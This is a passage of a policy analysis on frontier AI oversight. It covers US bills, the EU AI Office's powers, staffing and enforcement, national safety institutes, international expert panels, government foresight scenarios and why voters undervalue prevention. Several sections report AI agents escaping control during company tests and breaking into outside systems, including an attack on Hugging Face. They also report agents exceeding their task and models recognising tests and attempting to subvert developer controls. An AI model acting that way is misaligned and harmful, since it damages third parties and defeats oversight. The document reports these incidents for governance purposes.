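Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills to avoid sending one huge bill to as many as eight committees. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced with other members on 23 July. It covers only developers of the most advanced models and sets heavier duties for larger ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report serious incidents and accept independent audits.

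The wider package would also override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that federal rules would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. One national set of rules would be simpler for developers. But if Congress replaced the state laws and left the centre's funding at $10 million or $20 million a year, the country could have less oversight than before.

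Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would rely on the government instead. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, access to certain models before releasing them. They would also have to explain how they trained and tested the models, information that Britain's institute often lacks. The NSA would have 30 days to look for dangerous abilities, or 60 with an extension, and a company could generally release the model only after making the changes the agency recommended.

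If the government missed its deadline, though, the company could release the model anyway. This protects developers from endless delay, but it means the law would be effective only if the agency had enough testers to finish on time.

None of these bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped that Congress could combine several of them for a vote in December, and any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll suggesting that AI and data centres mattered a great deal to more than half of voters. The next House speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take work away from their own committees.

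## The European Union's AI Office and similar bodies in other countries

The European Union already has a law that makes frontier AI developers answer to a public body, which the American bills only propose. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The Commission enforces them through its AI Office, which has sole authority over general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

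### What developers must do

Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation and tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do. The company must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the material it used for training.

The Act adds heavier duties for models that carry "systemic risk", meaning possible harm on a large scale. According to Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, the developer has to test the model, including by attacking it on purpose to find weaknesses, and then assess and reduce the risks. It also has to report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. Publishing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers, including chemical,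 biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

A model falls into this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to EU Reporter, and the developer must then notify the Commission. FLOP are floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. A chip that did a thousand trillion of them every second would need about 317 years to reach the threshold, so 10,000 such chips would need about 12 days. This test is useful because a developer can apply it before anyone knows what the model can do. But the amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger, and as training methods improve, a model below the threshold may be able to do what once required a model above it.

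Most leading developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It gives them an agreed way to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, and it can expect more questions from the AI Office than the signatories get.

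### From a request to a ban

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains how the office's powers build on one another. If the office suspects that a company never properly checked whether its new model helps people break into computers, it can start by demanding the company's test results and other documents. Refusing the demand or giving a misleading answer is itself punishable, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out.

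If the documents are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it, and it can demand access to the source code. It can also start an evaluation after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. If the office finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the company to fix the problem, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the EU market. The company can try to avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

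The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion.

Officials can interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), and the Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Both could help officials find out how companies train their models, a problem that Britain's AI Security Institute has not solved.

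The Commission needed these powers in the spring of 2026, when it depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. OpenAI offered access to a model built for cybersecurity work, but after four or five meetings with Anthropic the Commission still had no access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. Since August the Commission has been able to require access.

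The Act is still much less strict than nuclear licensing. A developer can release a model without the AI Office's approval, so a slow investigation works in the company's favour. The office also has to find any problems itself, whereas an applicant for a nuclear licence has to show that its reactor is safe.

### Money and staff

The AI Office is part of the Commission's digital department, and its budget is hard to separate from the department's. Euronews (2024) reported that when EU governments asked in early 2024 how the office would be financed, the Commission replied that the EU's 2021–27 budget included no extra money for it. The Commission expected the office to need about 100 people and planned to transfer 20 of them from existing staff.

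The office had 145 staff in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The AI safety unit, which oversees the most advanced models, had 38, and the regulation and compliance unit had 34. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, gives 37 for the safety unit. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds.

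About half of the office therefore works on something other than these two units' tasks. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists four more units, which cover robotics, innovation policy, health and socially useful applications. The office is supposed to speed up the use of AI in Europe as well as supervise the companies that make it. This is a mild form of the conflict that led Congress to split the Atomic Energy Commission. The office has less incentive to go easy on these companies than that agency had with the industry it regulated, because it does not build frontier models or pay for the American ones it supervises. The more immediate problem is that the total of 145 makes the regulator look about twice as large as it is.

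The two enforcement units write guidelines, help 27 countries apply the Act consistently, develop tests for dangerous abilities, check developers' documents and investigate breaches. Recent changes to the Act have added to this work by putting the office in charge of many products built on general-purpose models, including products from the model's own developer and AI features inside the largest online platforms and search engines. From 2028 the office must also run a "sandbox", a supervised setting in which companies can try out new systems, according to the Council of the EU.

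Several people have tried to say how many staff this takes:

- Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, asked in the European Business Review in December 2024 for more than 200 people in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025.
- The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.
- The office itself planned in November 2025 to hire 53 more people, mainly to centralise enforcement and run the sandbox (MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*).

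In July 2026 the Commission proposed 38 extra posts. AP reported them as settled, but they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 went to the two enforcement units, the units would have 110 people between them. No calculation has been published for any of the staffing targets, and Voss based his partly on the team of 200 that Virkkunen had promised for the EU's law on online platforms. Still, the office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies, almost as many as the safety unit has staff.

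Hiring has been slow. According to Euronews (2025), the office had 100 staff in May 2025 and hoped to have 140 by the end of that year. It seems to have reached that number only in 2026. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and it went to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

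Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* blames the slow hiring largely on the EU's rigid salary scales. The office has still recruited some strong specialists, including one from Google and one from Britain's institute, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The office also buys outside help, and the European Commission has invited bids for technical work that includes testing the safety of AI agents.

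### Agents that escaped

The office faced its first test just before its powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and at the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

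In late August the Commission sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) calls this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of questions covered how developers secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release, and the other went to companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training material.

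The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October Virkkunen said that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many escapes there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen explained the reason to journalists in Lisbon. The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This seriously weakens any duty to report incidents, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. More than 700 agents took part in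 the attack on Hugging Face, so reconstructing such an event is a large job. A regulator that wants complete reports will also have to check whether developers monitor their agents well enough to produce them.

The companies may have a legal defence. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, which would exclude an accident during internal testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official responded that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example.

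The official's reading is sensible, since an exemption for research should not protect a company whose experiment damages someone else's computers. But it would let the office act only after containment had failed. The office could then punish the company, but it might have no right to inspect the containment before the test. It may also have trouble showing an effect on the EU market, because Hugging Face is an American company. That probably explains why the Commission wanted to know which incidents had happened in Europe.

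In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the Commission's thinking argue instead that the escapes might count as failures of risk assessment. This would shift attention from the test to what the company should have foreseen before running it. It would suit the Act's purpose better, but the Commission would still have to persuade a court that the duty to assess risk covers internal research. Timing is also an issue, because the July incidents happened after the duties took effect but before the Commission could impose fines.

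On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent the companies requests for information and was assessing their replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the office had not opened a formal case against either company.

That is not unusually slow. The Digital Services Act, the Commission's online platform law, began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months, but its early cases produced no fines in the first year. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". A case opened in January would still fall within that period.

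The Commission also has to consider how the US government would react to a fine. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google in July under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened severe consequences. Almost all the developers that matter most to the AI Office are American or Chinese. Unlike Britain, the EU has a market large enough that they would be reluctant to leave it, but any large fine could still start a trade dispute.

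With so few staff, the office has to choose its targets carefully. Touzet wants it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns for digital rights, warns it against spending all its effort on the risks that make headlines, such as hacking and loss of control. Both concerns are reasonable, but the safety unit should spend most of its time on work that nobody else can do. No other team in the EU has the power to investigate frontier models, while data protection and consumer authorities can pursue many other harms.

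### Institutes in other countries

Many other governments have chosen institutes closer to the British model. The table shows how seven countries set theirs up, according to government announcements at the time, and lists some of their AI rules. The rules for Japan, South Korea, Singapore and China come from Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*.

| Country | How the institute began | Rules on AI |
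|---|---|---|
| Canada | Launched in 2024 with C$50 million over five years | Voluntary code for developers of generative AI, from 2023 |
| Japan | Launched in 2024 inside a public agency for information technology | Law to promote AI, with guidelines for business |
| South Korea | Launched in 2024 inside a state electronics research institute, with about 30 staff planned | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |
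| Singapore | A university centre, founded with S$50 million in 2022, took on the role in 2024 | Voluntary scheme for testing generative AI |
| India | Announced in 2025 as a hub working through universities and other partners | Non-binding guidelines, from 2025 |
| France | Formed in 2025 from existing public bodies, with no new legal entity | The EU's AI Act |
| China | A network of existing research bodies, launched in 2025; Beijing also has its own institute | Rules on generative AI, labelling, human-like chatbots and agents |

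These efforts started small. Canada's promised funding averages C$10 million a year, which in US dollars is somewhat less than Congress gives the US centre for testing AI models. France and India relied mainly on existing organisations. This saves money and avoids competing for the same few experts, but it can mean that nobody has testing as their main job.

The seven governments' institutes test models, do research and advise. None was set up as a regulator, and any power to compel a company belongs to other bodies. In China, for example, the Cyberspace Administration and other ministries issue the rules. In France, the AI Office in Brussels has the power to investigate general-purpose models. A country can therefore have strict rules and a weak institute, or the reverse, so counting institutes is a poor way to measure either.

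Small institutes can do more by working together. Bodies from Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea and other countries belong to an international network that has tested AI agents jointly. In February 2026 the network published points of agreement on how to run automated tests. Shared methods let a small institute use a test it lacks the resources to develop, but they do not give it access to an unreleased model.

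### A survey of 24 countries

The study by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh is the broadest recent attempt to compare governments' readiness for frontier AI. The World Internet Conference, a body based in China, published it in November 2026. The study covers 24 countries, 13 of them rich and only three from the World Bank's lower-middle and low income groups. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether a regulator has legal powers over AI, and used the answers to place the country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. They treated the top two tiers as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements".

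| Indicator | Countries in the top two tiers, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies | 14 |
| Safety research and risk assessment | 11 |
| Organisation, resources and capacity to implement | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Controls on deployment | 5 |

The pattern fits the weaker claim that governments invest, but not much. Two thirds of the countries had stable arrangements for writing standards, which costs little and which national standards bodies already know how to do. Fewer than a third had them for resources, and a quarter had them for incident reporting, which requires someone to receive the reports and act on them.

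The scoring rules make the contrast less clear than it looks. To reach the second tier on resources, a country needs a permanent body or post for AI governance, binding rules on the government's own use of AI, and one further item, such as a dedicated budget, a training course for civil servants or a public list of the AI systems the government uses. A country could therefore count among the seven without a dedicated budget. Another could spend generously on a testing institute and still not qualify because it had no binding rules for its own ministries.

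The test for standards seems easier to pass. A country can reach the second tier by adopting an international standard unchanged, joining the international committee that writes such standards, and publishing a plan for more. Some of the gap between 16 and 7 may therefore reflect how hard each test is rather than how much governments care. The comparison would be more useful if the indicator on resources counted only money and qualified staff.

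The researchers also relied on public evidence and recorded "no" when they found none, though they acknowledge that an arrangement can exist without a public document. This method probably understates readiness in secretive governments and in security work generally. But they chose countries partly because information was available, which probably makes the sample look better prepared than the world as a whole. As in the survey by Adams and colleagues, they counted EU law separately for each member state in the sample (France, Germany and Italy). The evidence on laws and institutions stops at 31 August 2026, when the AI Office had held its powers for four weeks.

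Several authors also have a stake in the results. Zeng Yi, who led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, belongs to the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, as do others in the writing group. The survey covers 24 countries, including China, and one question is whether a country has a national safety institute or an equivalent. The contributors include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which all develop AI models. None of this shows that the scores are biased, and the survey gives no overall ranking, which would be the most tempting misuse of them. It also publishes its questions and tier rules, so another team could rescore the same countries and compare the results.

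## Official forecasts and expert panels on frontier AI

Testing a model shows what it can do now, but governments also need to know where the technology is heading and how it may affect jobs, public institutions and the balance of power. Two international panels, a British foresight team and the US president's science council are working on these questions for governments. They depend on measurements of AI that governments have mostly left others to make.

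### The proposal of 2021

Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, who had recently co-founded Anthropic, argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments should measure AI themselves, much as they measure inflation or road traffic.

Whittlestone and Clark's method starts with something policymakers need to know. Officials find or create a measure of it, then repeat the measurement often enough to notice changes. Face recognition was one of their examples. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems and found that accuracy varied with a person's gender and skin type. NIST studied more than a hundred systems in 2019. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously, because companies keep updating their products.

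They also wanted governments to count research papers, follow scores on standard tests and estimate how much computing power developers used. A sudden rise in work on AI for cyberattacks, for example, might persuade a government to spend more on defence. Four of their eight suggested pilot projects concerned AI's effects on society and the economy. These would track which work tasks AI was taking over, which industries were adopting it, what harm it caused, and who controlled the talent, computing power and data.

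Much of this now exists, though often outside government. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, does a large share of the counting.

| Proposed in 2021 | Closest equivalent in 2026 | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing AI systems in use | Tests of frontier models, often before release | British and American governments |
| Tracking research and test scores | The AI Index and Epoch AI's data | Stanford University and a nonprofit |
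| Recording harm | Incident databases | The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
| Tracking adoption by industry | Surveys of businesses | National statistics offices |
| Tracking who controls computing power | Estimates from public information | Epoch AI and other researchers |

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments held back, other interests would fill the gap, most likely with private money. They were partly right. When the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) charted frontier models' progress, it took the scores from Epoch AI. OpenAI had funded the development of one of the three tests in the chart, and Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, had helped make another. But universities and charities also fill much of the gap.

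They also predicted that new AI products would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried laws. New products did surprise policymakers. The European Commission's April 2021 first draft of the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

The main weakness of Whittlestone and Clark's proposal was that governments would examine only what an ordinary customer could see. This limit made the plan cheap and easy for companies, including Clark's own, to accept, and it suited a time when developers published much of their research. It works badly now that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release.

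More recent proposals would therefore have governments collect information from inside AI companies. Barnett wants the law to require companies to report their hardware stocks, any incidents and their models' abilities. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect several figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. One is the share of research spending that goes on equipment rather than people. A rising share could be a sign that AI is doing more of the research. Another is the number of times AI systems tried to subvert their developers' controls. Regular figures would show trends that the EU AI Office's occasional demands for documents would not.

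### Two scientific panels

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report. More than 30 people write it, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. Senior researchers, companies, campaign groups and experts nominated by governments then review a full draft, but the writers decide what to change.

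More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the European Union, nominated experts. The published list does not include the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Britain's AI Security Institute supplied nine of the 14 members of the secretariat, and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, supplied the other five.

Bengio and colleagues found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers might miss dangerous abilities. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025, but most such efforts remained voluntary.

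Bengio's team thinks that by 2030 AI progress could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) describes OECD scenarios with a similar range, and the OECD thinks current evidence can't rule any of them out. Reporting such a wide range is honest, but it gives a minister little help in choosing between policies. The findings also go out of date quickly. By December 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Bengio's team publishes shorter updates between editions, which helps keep the findings current.

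The UN panel is newer and covers more subjects, including languages, child safety and human rights. The General Assembly created it in 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. They first met in March and finished a preliminary report by July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), the secretary-general introduced the panel as a way to help close the "AI knowledge gap".

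The panel's central finding is that AI's abilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see results that developers choose to share. Even in rich countries, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. In November Anthropic reported 74 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools during the test.

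The panel can also respond to events. In September, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, it published a brief on AI agents. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, he said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control: a misguided goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that allow it. He said that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel did not predict a large-scale loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

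The General Assembly excluded military AI from the panel's mandate, so the panel also leaves out chemical and biological dangers where they concern the military. An account of AI and power that omits armed forces is seriously incomplete, even though governments are unlikely to publish much about these subjects.

Both panels review existing research and run no tests of their own, so they learn little about models that companies keep private. They have divided the work sensibly. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from their 2026 edition, partly because the UN panel would cover broader concerns. But Bengio leads one panel and co-leads the other, so their reports are less independent of each other than they look.

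### Britain's scenarios, three years on

Britain's Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. It found that there were no agreed measures of the most dangerous traits in AI models. Whittlestone and Clark had urged governments to develop better measures two years earlier.

GO-Science also wrote five scenarios for 2030 that varied in what models could do, who owned them, how safe they were, how people used them and how countries got along. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* was meant to help officials develop policies that would work in several possible futures. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Government Office for Science published AI 2030 Scenarios report*, the full report came out only on 28 April 2025. The research was by then more than 18 months old.

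| Scenario from 2023 | What it described | The position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Powerful open models cause harm through accidents and misuse | Agents have caused serious accidents, but the best known involved closed models during companies' own tests |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Companies automate work with capable but narrow systems, and the public objects | General-purpose models are doing the work, and evidence on job losses is mixed |
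| AI "Wild West" | Many different groups run moderately capable systems, and criminal use spreads | Criminals do use AI, but a few companies control the strongest models |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A very general system spreads through the economy, and nobody can test it fully | Leading models outgrow many tests and sometimes recognise them |
| AI Disappoints | Progress and adoption are slow, and investors lose interest | Progress, adoption and investment have all been rapid |

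The scenario "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" is the closest match to what has happened, and it has arrived well before 2030. Because scenarios are not predictions, the exercise would not be a failure even if the other four matched poorly. A more useful test is whether the five together prepared officials for what happened.

The five scenarios missed an important danger. None centred on a company losing control of its own agents during internal tests, as happened to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Rules based on these scenarios would probably focus on models the public can use or download and overlook internal testing. The scenarios also did not centre on a friendly government withholding models from Britain, as the White House briefly did in September 2026.

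Even the parts that proved relevant did not always change behaviour. GO-Science described accidents with unpredictable AI in 2023, yet Britain's own AI Security Institute had no live monitoring when its agents went beyond their task in July 2026. Such scenarios are of little use unless the people running the agents turn them into checklists.

GO-Science replaced the earlier scenarios in 2026 because AI's abilities, investment and adoption had all changed so much, as had world politics. A notice from the law firm Lewis Silkin, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), shows the new report was out by 15 June. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* uses the same method with six uncertainties, and its scenarios are Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. They range from slow progress with less disruption than expected to a take-off with large economic effects, according to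 Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). The new set appeared weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so officials may soon need to revise it too.

### The American studies

President Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology has also been asked to report on AI's risks. Its members traditionally serve unpaid. One co-chair is David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Sacks among the outside participants in the Super Intelligence Force.

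The task force is preparing its own report on AI's risks and the federal government's responsibilities. It has 120 days, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*, so the report is due around the start of February 2027. Neither the task force nor the council had published findings by early December.

The force's charter settles some of the most important questions in advance. Under it, members are to review the risks and the current ways of reporting incidents, then recommend a stronger federal response under existing powers. They would have to go beyond these instructions to conclude that the country needed a new law. Officials said that risk would still be managed mainly through industry. Jay Clayton, who leads the force, has also stressed the danger of falling behind foreign rivals.

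The force has one advantage over the international panels in that its members include the vice-president and the treasury and defence secretaries, who could act on its findings the same day. But it is much less independent than either panel.

### Jobs, institutions and power

Governments now fund some foresight about what AI models will be able to do and how they might cause a disaster, but they give much less attention to how AI may change work, public institutions and the distribution of power. Page counts give a rough idea of the difference. Bengio and colleagues devote about 51 pages to risks, including 39 on misuse and malfunctions and only five on the labour market.

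The UN panel devotes more space to social effects, but it could not draw confident conclusions about many of them. It cites Stanford research that found a fall of roughly 15 per cent in the relative employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI. The same researchers put the gap at 19 per cent in August 2026. A Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or pay. The panel's explanation is that the same technology can have different results under different institutions.

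If so, no test of a model can show how it will affect employment. Someone also has to study worker training, labour law and how firms reorganise work in each country. Most existing economic studies cover rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so they provide little evidence on street traders or small workshops.

Britain has the clearest figures for public spending. The Treasury has promised £10 million a year for studying AI and jobs. This equals 15% of the AI Security Institute's budget, and will fall to about 10% when the institute receives its extra money. It is also about one dollar for every $44,000 that companies worldwide invested in AI in 2025. In 2024 the government also offered up to £8.5 million in grants for research on how society can withstand AI's effects.

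These sums leave out a good deal of research on AI and work that universities, statistics offices and central banks fund from their ordinary budgets. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, for example, helped produce forecasts of AI's economic effects in March 2026. Total spending on research into AI and work is therefore larger than Britain's earmarked money suggests, but nobody seems to have added it up.

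A comparable figure for institutions and power is hard to find in any country. The UN panel's discussion of power mostly describes the present. Companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, and the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. The panel warns that such concentration could weaken democratic accountability, but it offers no scenarios for how. It has proposed further briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and financial markets, but none yet on jobs or concentrated power.

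There is a reasonable case for studying disasters first. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that AI's effects on employment and education build up gradually, which leaves more time to respond, whereas criminal misuse is already doing harm. A biological attack also cannot be undone, unlike a failed retraining scheme, which a government can change.

But slow effects need early measurement, because nobody can go back and collect a baseline later. Concentrated power may also be hard to reverse, since those who hold it can resist losing it. For these subjects, a modest, steady budget that starts now would be worth more than a large one that starts after the damage is obvious.

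### Reports that no government has to answer

Most of the experts have other employers. UN panel members serve in a personal capacity, and the *International AI Safety Report* was written largely by people from universities and nonprofits. GO-Science thanked its experts in 2023 for helping "often with unreasonable deadlines". Relying on outside experts brings in people governments could seldom hire, but they can work only part-time and may leave when their main jobs get busy.

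The UN panel also depends on a few donors. It thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund linked to eBay's founder, and says it could not have done its work without its supporters. The panel advises 193 countries, but it could lose much of its support if one or two donors changed their priorities.

AI companies supply much of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues rely on the companies' own security analyses for signs that groups linked to governments use AI in cyberattacks. Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also reviewed the 2026 edition of the report. Their comments can correct mistakes about unpublished systems but cannot replace independently checked data.

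No government has to respond to these reports. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and the UN panel may not prescribe policy. GO-Science says its scenarios are "not a statement of government policy". The United Nations arranged for the panel to present its findings to governments in Geneva in July, and Mila says the next annual report will inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027.

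An expert panel can describe the evidence without making recommendations so that China and the European Union can both send experts, even though they disagree about how to regulate AI. But ministers then have no specific proposal to accept or reject, so they never have to explain why they did nothing.

Whittlestone and Clark warned that a government might create a measurement body that never connected with the people making decisions, and advised starting with questions that particular officials needed answered. The German study of ChatGPT worked this way, because a parliamentary committee asked for it and then used it at a hearing. Governments that nominate experts to the international panels could similarly promise to reply in writing to each report within, say, six months, and to give reasons for rejecting any of its findings.

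## Why governments seldom pay for oversight and foresight

The American testing centre still receives about $10 million a year, although the president's science adviser, the Republican who sponsors its bill and the senior Democrat on his committee all want it to have more. The remedy depends on why spending is so low. Publicity might help if voters never hear about the work, but publicity alone probably will not help if companies block it. It is also possible that the work is not worth much, in which case spending does not need to rise.

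### Voters and prevention

The most common explanation blames voters. Prevention costs money now, and when it succeeds, nothing happens.

Suppose a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of striking in any year. The chance that a four-year term passes without one is 0.98 to the fourth power, or about 92 per cent. A government programme that halves the yearly risk raises that chance to about 96 per cent. If the disaster would cost $50 billion, the programme saves about $1.9 billion per term on average, so it is a bargain at $1 billion. But in about 92 terms out of 100 the country would have been fine without the programme, and in about four the disaster strikes anyway. The programme prevents a disaster in the other four, but nobody can tell those terms from the 92 in which no disaster was coming.

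A leader who acts also takes a political risk. *To Act or not to Act?* (2020), a mathematical model of a politician facing a possible disaster, assumes that voters remove the incumbent if the disaster happens. Voters may also punish an incumbent whose precautions later look wasteful.

The best-known evidence comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which matched federal disaster spending in about 3,100 American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. The study adjusted for national swings and compared each county with itself over time, so a county that always floods or always votes Republican could not distort the result.

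Healy and Malhotra found that US voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but they found no detectable reward for spending on preparedness, such as flood defences. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. In a separate calculation from national totals, they estimated that each extra vote took roughly $27,000 of relief. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

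Yet preparedness seems to have paid off well. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 per cent more on it over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by about $49 million, or $7.37 per dollar spent. When they included later cycles, assuming 4 per cent interest and that defences lose 6 per cent of their value each year, the total rose to about $15 per dollar.

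The well-known $15 figure is uncertain. The margin of error allows for a saving of anywhere from under $2 to about $13 in one cycle, though even the low end exceeds the cost. The figure is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list would probably save less.

Healy and Malhotra also looked for the reason. Projects that started and finished within one presidential term earned no more votes than longer ones, so delay cannot be the whole explanation. Who received the money did matter, as voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. An AI testing institute doesn't make direct payments to voters either.

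Studies elsewhere mostly find the same pattern in elections. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* examined French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. A natural disaster reduced a mayor's chances, and voters gave no credit for a prevention plan, even though such plans reduced the damage to the town's finances. California stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfire. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* found no overall gain for incumbents, and only modest gains where homeowners had previously had little trouble with insurance.

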